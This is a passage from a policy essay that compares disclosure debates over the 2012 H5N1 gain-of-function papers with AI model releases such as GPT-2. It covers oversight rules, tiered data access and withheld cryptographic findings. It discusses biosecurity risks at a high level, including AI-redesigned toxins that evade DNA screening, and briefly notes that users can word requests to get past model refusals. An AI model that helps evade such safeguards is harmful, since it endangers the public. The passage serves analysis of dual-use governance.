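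The chosen strain had two of the changes described in Kawaoka's paper, which the board had unanimously agreed to publish. The Cambodian case is therefore weaker evidence for publishing Fouchier's paper. It also doesn't clearly show that open publication was necessary, because the CDC and WHO laboratories would have been among the first to receive the redacted details if controlled access had existed.

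Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) judged in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the promised benefits "have yet to materialize". A matched vaccine takes at least three to six months to roll out, too late to have affected the peak in Cambodia. In an experiment they also cite, researchers took the changes that had let older H5N1 strains spread between ferrets and put them into a more recent strain, which did not spread. Someone monitoring viruses for the published changes could therefore raise a false alarm, or miss a virus that had become able to spread through different changes.

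### The argument over H5N1 in cattle

The dispute resumed after H5N1 turned up in American dairy cows in early 2024. Richard Webby, who directs a WHO flu centre and helped write the 2014 account of the vaccine work, told the Los Angeles Times (*Why scientists say we are fighting H5N1 bird flu*) that officials would have understood the virus better if gain-of-function research had been more widely accepted. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher at Emory University, said the earlier experiments had helped scientists prepare. Michael Imperiale, who had voted to publish both papers in 2012, said the papers had established that the virus could jump to mammals.

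Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, made a more specific case in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*. The two groups had found different changes, but the important ones affected the same viral protein and had similar effects. Researchers now check that protein when a new H5N1 virus appears and give viruses with worrying changes priority for vaccine development. This partly answers the objection that results from one strain do not carry over to another, because knowing which protein to check may still help even when a particular change behaves differently in another strain.

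Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, replied that officials needed to know which animals had the virus, which people had been exposed and how ill they became. He could not think of a way gain-of-function experiments could answer those questions, and said the H5N1 papers had given nobody new information they could use to protect people. Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist, added that more knowledge would have made little difference to an outbreak that regulators had shown so little interest in.

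Later events partly support each side. Brock, Pulit-Penaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Isolated from Dairy Farm Worker, Michigan, USA*, found that a natural virus from a farm worker spread through the air between ferrets without killing them. The ability that the 2012 papers warned about had therefore arisen naturally. Yet H5N1 still does not spread efficiently between people, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) wrote on 30 November in *How to Cause a Bird Flu Pandemic*. She also describes farm workers with symptoms whom nobody has tested, some of whom fear losing their jobs or being detained by immigration officers. A list of dangerous mutations is of little use if nobody collects virus samples to check for them.

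The evidence suggests that publication had a modest benefit. The papers helped specialists decide which viruses to worry about, but nobody has shown that they prevented an outbreak or greatly sped up vaccine development.

Much of Lipsitch's case is about whether scientists should do such experiments at all. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argue that an experiment's benefits must outweigh its risks and be unobtainable by safer means. By the time the board saw the flu papers, the original laboratories had already run the risk of an accident, so a benefit too small to justify the experiments might still have justified publishing the results. But publication can encourage other laboratories to repeat dangerous work, and each repetition creates a new risk of an accident.

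### What the absence of known harm can show

Nobody is known to have used the H5N1 papers in an attack. This is evidence that publication does not cause frequent harm, but only weak evidence that it carries no risk of a rare catastrophe. If publication had created a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through the 14 years since 2012 without one would still be about 87 per cent.

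For GPT-2, an absence of observed misuse should be more informative, because people expected many small abuses that would start quickly. By November 2019, OpenAI had found people discussing misuse but no actual misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* sorts potential attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. OpenAI looked for the less sophisticated attackers on online forums, but it could not learn there what states and skilled criminals were doing.

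That blind spot matters less because states could have trained a similar model themselves. The people who gained most from free weights were those with few resources, and OpenAI was most likely to notice them. A larger weakness is that OpenAI's evidence ends at the release of the full model, so it doesn't cover what people did with that model afterwards. Machine-written text is also hard to identify, and even harder to trace to one model once others have been released.

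Shevlane and Dafoe would add that researchers should judge a line of research, not just one paper or model. Even if GPT-2 was harmless, publishing the methods behind it might not have been. Some people thought the model was harmless because its output was hard to steer, but developers soon built models that could write an article to fit a given headline.

### Where virology and AI differ

Lewis and colleagues note that scientific papers seldom convey the practical know-how of laboratory work, which may be an important barrier to misuse. A released AI model already works, so using its weights requires no such know-how. But this is largely a difference between papers and products, and both fields produce both. An AI paper without code or weights resembles the flu papers, while releasing weights is more like handing out samples of the virus. The H5N1 dispute is therefore a closer comparison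 for deciding whether to publish a method than for deciding whether to release a model.

AI models that can assist with biology have narrowed the gap. Lewis and colleagues consider information especially hazardous when it can substitute for something else an attacker lacks. A model that helps a novice solve laboratory problems could supply some of the skill that papers leave out, making both old and new papers easier to use.

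Defences also differ, because people can fight a virus with vaccines and drugs, whereas much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Still, defences against viruses are not always better. There is no vaccine against HIV, and a flu vaccine has to reach billions of people.

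The approach to disclosure that AI researchers borrowed from computer security in 2019 fits AI more closely when the risk is cyberattack, because programmers can repair software flaws and distribute the repairs. But releasing a model that finds flaws, unlike disclosing a single flaw, would require defenders to find and patch many flaws before attackers reached them, so it matters a great deal who gets the model first.

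The difference in who does the research is harder to dismiss. The same government agency funded both H5N1 projects, and funders can impose conditions. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that in July 2026 the US government ended federal support for what it calls "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The policy does not yet cover privately funded work, and AI companies fund most of their own research. They also compete, so a company that waits may lose customers as well as credit for a discovery. Training the most capable models is expensive, which limits how many companies would have to agree to wait, but any of them could still refuse.

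People feared many small harms from GPT-2, so OpenAI could release a weaker model, watch what happened and adjust. Nobody could sensibly have tested the danger of the H5N1 papers that way. Of the differences between the two cases, this one has narrowed most, because an AI model that could help someone cause a pandemic carries the kind of risk that worried the biosecurity board reviewing the flu papers. Staged release is a poor way to test for that risk. Lewis and colleagues advise treating uncertainty about such a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating it would usually do more damage than overestimating it.

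## Deciding who reviews, when, and who may see what is withheld

Even a sound judgement about harm is of little use if it comes too late. When the NSABB first read the flu papers in October 2011, both teams had already finished their experiments and Fouchier had described his results at a conference, so the board could influence only what the journals printed.

### Reviewing research before publication

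Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the board, thinks such decisions should be made much earlier. He told a workshop on computational biology, summarised in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), that the publication stage is "way too late in the process" to stop dangerous research from spreading. He said that scientists can take a paper from one journal to the next until one publishes it, and that most people who review papers for security risks do not really know what the concerns are. Imperiale had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the board. He wanted scientists to learn about these risks before they begin a project.

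Imperiale also said that the journals, the authors and NIH had not heeded the board's first recommendation. It is true that nobody published a redacted paper, but the authors and the health department had accepted the advice, and both journals had held the papers back for months. The recommendation failed mainly because nobody built the access system, and then the board changed its mind.

NSABB had come to favour early review by November 2012. Its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) advises institutions to review a project when scientists conceive it, while they carry it out and whenever they communicate results. Reviewers can ask for a safer experiment that answers the same question only if they see the project before the work is finished.

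An early review could easily have caught the flu experiments, because an NIH institute had funded the teams to find out what makes H5N1 spread more easily. Yet Gottron and Shea (2012), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress, found that NIH did not know the results were dual-use until the teams submitted their manuscripts. Early review cannot replace a check before publication, however, because some dangerous results come as a surprise. In 2001, researchers working on mousepox accidentally found a way to make vaccination against it fail in mice, which raised fears that somebody could do the same with smallpox.

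### US oversight since 2012

In late March 2012, as the board was reconsidering the flu papers, the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment, including any that would make a pathogen spread more easily. NIH found 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins, but classed only ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of which involved flu.

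Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the rules that followed. In 2013 the health department began reviewing, at a level above the funding agency, proposals to make H5N1 spread between mammals. Researchers had to show that such a virus could evolve naturally, that no safer method would answer their question, and that they expected to share the results broadly. Researchers whose results might need redaction would have struggled to meet the last condition.

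Accidents at government laboratories prompted tighter rules in 2014. The laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. That October, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make the viruses that cause flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The health department lifted its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new framework for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to produce a highly transmissible and virulent human pathogen. The framework called for researchers to communicate results "responsibly", whereas the 2013 rules had called for them to do so broadly.

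Some researchers objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project in order to learn whether it should have begun. A more serious problem is that the department reviewed only four proposals under the framework in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of another, and rejected one. But in a survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of those 63 misunderstood the definition, or most of this research escaped review.

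A 2024 policy combined the rules for dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, but in May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that called for its replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In July 2026 the government ended that funding. Since 2012, the government has moved from asking journals to omit details to refusing to fund the experiments. These rules have never covered privately funded research.

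### When AI researchers review their work

AI conferences mostly review a paper's risks after it is submitted, which Imperiale considers too late. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist, and its reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers. This makes authors think about consequences, but many have already posted the paper online by then, sometimes with the code. Companies can also release a model without submitting anything to a conference.

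Reviews inside laboratories can start sooner. Large AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before they release them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out how each company does this. After such a review, the company can still change the model or stop its release. This kind of review also suits AI because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when no one else has it yet.

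Laboratories that work on both AI and biology are still improvising their rules for review and release. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop that his laboratory was extending its biosecurity reviews to computational research but lacked the tools and policies to decide consistently which data and models to release. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation that builds biological AI models, had trouble finding guidance and brought in outside experts to help it write its own.

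### Who should make the decision

Researchers understand their own work best, but they want to publish it and may be poor judges of how others could use it. At a 2012 workshop on the H5N1 dispute, one participant said that scientists always think of the person who misuses their results as somebody else (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013).

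Journal editors are more detached, though they too gain from striking papers. Many agreed in 2003 to consider whether submissions could help someone make weapons. But the two journals in the H5N1 case disagreed about redaction. According to Gottron and Shea, *Nature* commissioned its own risk assessment, which favoured full publication, and its editors then ruled out redacting key details or limiting access to them in future. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for giving sensitive details to people who needed them. When journals differ, authors can submit to the more permissive one.

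The American Society for Microbiology set up a committee after the dispute to examine risky papers submitted to its journals. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that the committee had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper on safety or security grounds. This could mean dangerous papers are rare, or that reviewers find it hard to refuse finished work.

An advisory board can bring in people who know about security, law and public health. The NSABB also worked fairly fast, reaching its first recommendation in less than six weeks. But NIH had funded the experiments, managed the board and organised the March meeting that Osterholm called slanted, and many members held NIH grants. The board was also a US body dealing with a worldwide problem. In *The fight over flu* (2012), Fouchier and Osterhaus complained that most people killed by H5N1 had lived in Asia and the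 Middle East, yet the whole research community seemed to be following one country's advice.

Governments can compel people to obey only within their own borders. The American health department had no power over the journals, and it had earlier failed to persuade the publisher of a paper on botulinum toxin to withhold it. The Dutch government could threaten Fouchier with prison. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that, according to Fouchier, the Dutch had to act before he formally submitted the revised paper, because *Science* would then have a constitutional right to publish it. For several weeks, the American government wanted the paper published while the Dutch government blocked it.

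An AI company is often author, funder and publisher at once, so no editor or outside funder checks its researchers' work before publication. The company also has most of the relevant expertise. It would be reasonable for the company to identify the risk and for an outside body with no stake in the result to decide what to do about it. The Partnership on AI has suggested an advisory body along these lines, but such a body would need to see unreleased models and have counterparts abroad.

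In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose safeguards for controlling biological data that would also suit AI. They want a neutral arbiter that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders, a deadline for each decision, and a right of appeal. They point to the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data, which can take months to decide and whose decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. Deadlines matter even more in AI, where restraint over GPT-2 lasted only about six months.

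### Why nobody could share the redacted flu details

NSABB's first recommendation required a way to share flu findings only with selected people who needed them, an option between open publication and government classification. The board acknowledged that no such mechanism existed.

Participants at the WHO meeting in February 2012 asked who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, and how it could send the details securely and keep them confidential. The meeting's report, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprint, called the practical problems "insurmountable". Gottron and Shea add that someone would have had to set penalties for passing the details on and decide what recipients could publish from their own work that built on them. Ken Berns, a member of the NSABB, says in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that "no agency was willing to take it on".

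Redaction also made it legally harder to reach the people the access system was supposed to serve, because export controls exempt basic research only while scientists share it openly. WRVO explains that the two groups lost this exemption when they agreed to limit distribution, and could no longer freely discuss the work with colleagues overseas. Even the foreign experts at the board's March meeting could read the revised papers only after officials obtained American and Dutch export licences, and they had to hand back their paper copies.

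The same difficulty affects early review. Gottron and Shea point out that if a US grant requires a security review before publication, the research no longer counts as exempt from export controls. A laboratory might then need an export licence to explain its work to a foreign student in the same building.

NIH's director had also cited other countries' freedom-of-information laws, presumably because a public laboratory abroad might have to release the details to anyone who asked. The details had to reach a large, scattered group, including laboratories in the countries where H5N1 was circulating. Sharing them with more laboratories would have strengthened surveillance but made a leak more likely.

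Accounts differ on whether officials thought such a system was impossible or just not ready. Imperiale told WRVO that officials had said legal and security obstacles ruled it out. NSABB said it was told that the government had not yet found a mechanism but was still looking. Gottron and Shea thought enough federal money might overcome the obstacles, since the government already vetted researchers who handled certain dangerous pathogens. Lack of preparation is therefore the better explanation. Officials had a little over three months between announcing the recommendation and the March meeting to design an international system, and two finished papers were already awaiting publication.

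### Access through an interface

AI developers have an option that the flu researchers lacked. They can let people use a model through an interface without giving them a copy, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. A company can then check who its users are, refuse dangerous requests, keep records and cut off anyone who misuses the model.

This works much better for a model than for a method. Once a scientist has read how to do an experiment, nobody can withdraw that knowledge. Brase made a similar point about releasing biological design systems: "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." An interface lets the company keep control of the weights, but not of the answers people obtain. Users may also find ways to word requests that the model does not refuse. Outside scientists cannot fully examine a model they reach only through an interface, and the company decides who may use it and on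 what terms.

### The IBBIS system

Microsoft tried controlled access for a scientific paper in 2025. Companies that make custom DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, and Microsoft's researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that this screening missed them. *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers worked confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months to improve the screening. They published in *Science* that October, after the improvements were widely in use.

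Microsoft still had to decide what to do with data and code that could show someone how to evade screening. It consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, who disagreed, some urging full openness and others restraint. Microsoft decided to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, which sorts it into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive.

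Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system. The rules allow for releasing material once the danger has passed and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access. During the H5N1 dispute, *Science* had asked for a written access plan before it would redact Fouchier's paper.

IBBIS has answers to most of the questions that the WHO meeting failed to resolve, but Microsoft had an easier problem because most of the defensive benefit did not depend on who could read the withheld data. The DNA companies had received their improved screening before the paper appeared. In 2012, the laboratories monitoring H5N1 needed the sensitive details. Vetting also protects better against strangers than against insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist in the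 US Army's own biodefence programme, who would probably have passed most checks.

### Risk tiers for pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling some data before AI developers can train on it. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. But when researchers trained it further on human viruses, it became better at predicting sequences it had not seen. Anyone with the weights and suitable data could do something similar, so leaving data out of a model's training gives little protection if the data is freely available.

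The proposal has five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The second covers basic genetic and structural data on viruses, the third data on how viruses move between species, and the fourth data on how human viruses spread and cause disease. The highest level covers changes that make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains. The central findings of the flu papers would probably belong there.

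Controls become stricter at each level, from logging downloads to checking identity and then approving each use. For the top two levels, scientists would run their code on the data inside a secure computing system, and reviewers would check the results before anything left the system. This resembles access through an interface, because users can learn from the data without taking a copy.

The scheme would apply only to new data, so it could not withdraw what the flu papers made public. It would also lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, when laboratories need to share data quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary. They assume that data on what a virus does is especially useful for training dangerous models, but some models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If these predictions keep improving, the less restricted levels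 may hold much of what an attacker needs.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) explains that they made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies plan to adopt those standards by mid-2027, sooner than they had intended.

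The companies decided what to withhold. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked them to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' joint statement does not announce a pause, but says they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop people using their models to develop new attacks. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the US government and confirmed that it was valid and affected algorithms in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

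As with the flu papers, two groups reached similar results independently, which suggests that others could too. But defenders are better placed this time, because a bank can replace old cryptography without knowing how to break it, whereas a laboratory monitoring H5N1 could not look for the dangerous changes without knowing what they were. Keeping the methods secret therefore does defenders little harm and gives them time to switch. It is more harmful to withhold the algorithms' names, because defenders then cannot tell which systems to replace first.

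Two companies and the US government have so far decided whom to tell. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so it has reasons both to get a weakness fixed and to keep it secret. Other countries that use the same algorithms must rely on what these parties choose to share. Fouchier and Osterhaus objected to a similar situation in 2012, when they argued that one country should not decide for everyone.

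The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause by the two companies would not stop others from finding the same weaknesses, and could leave defenders with less warning of the next ones.
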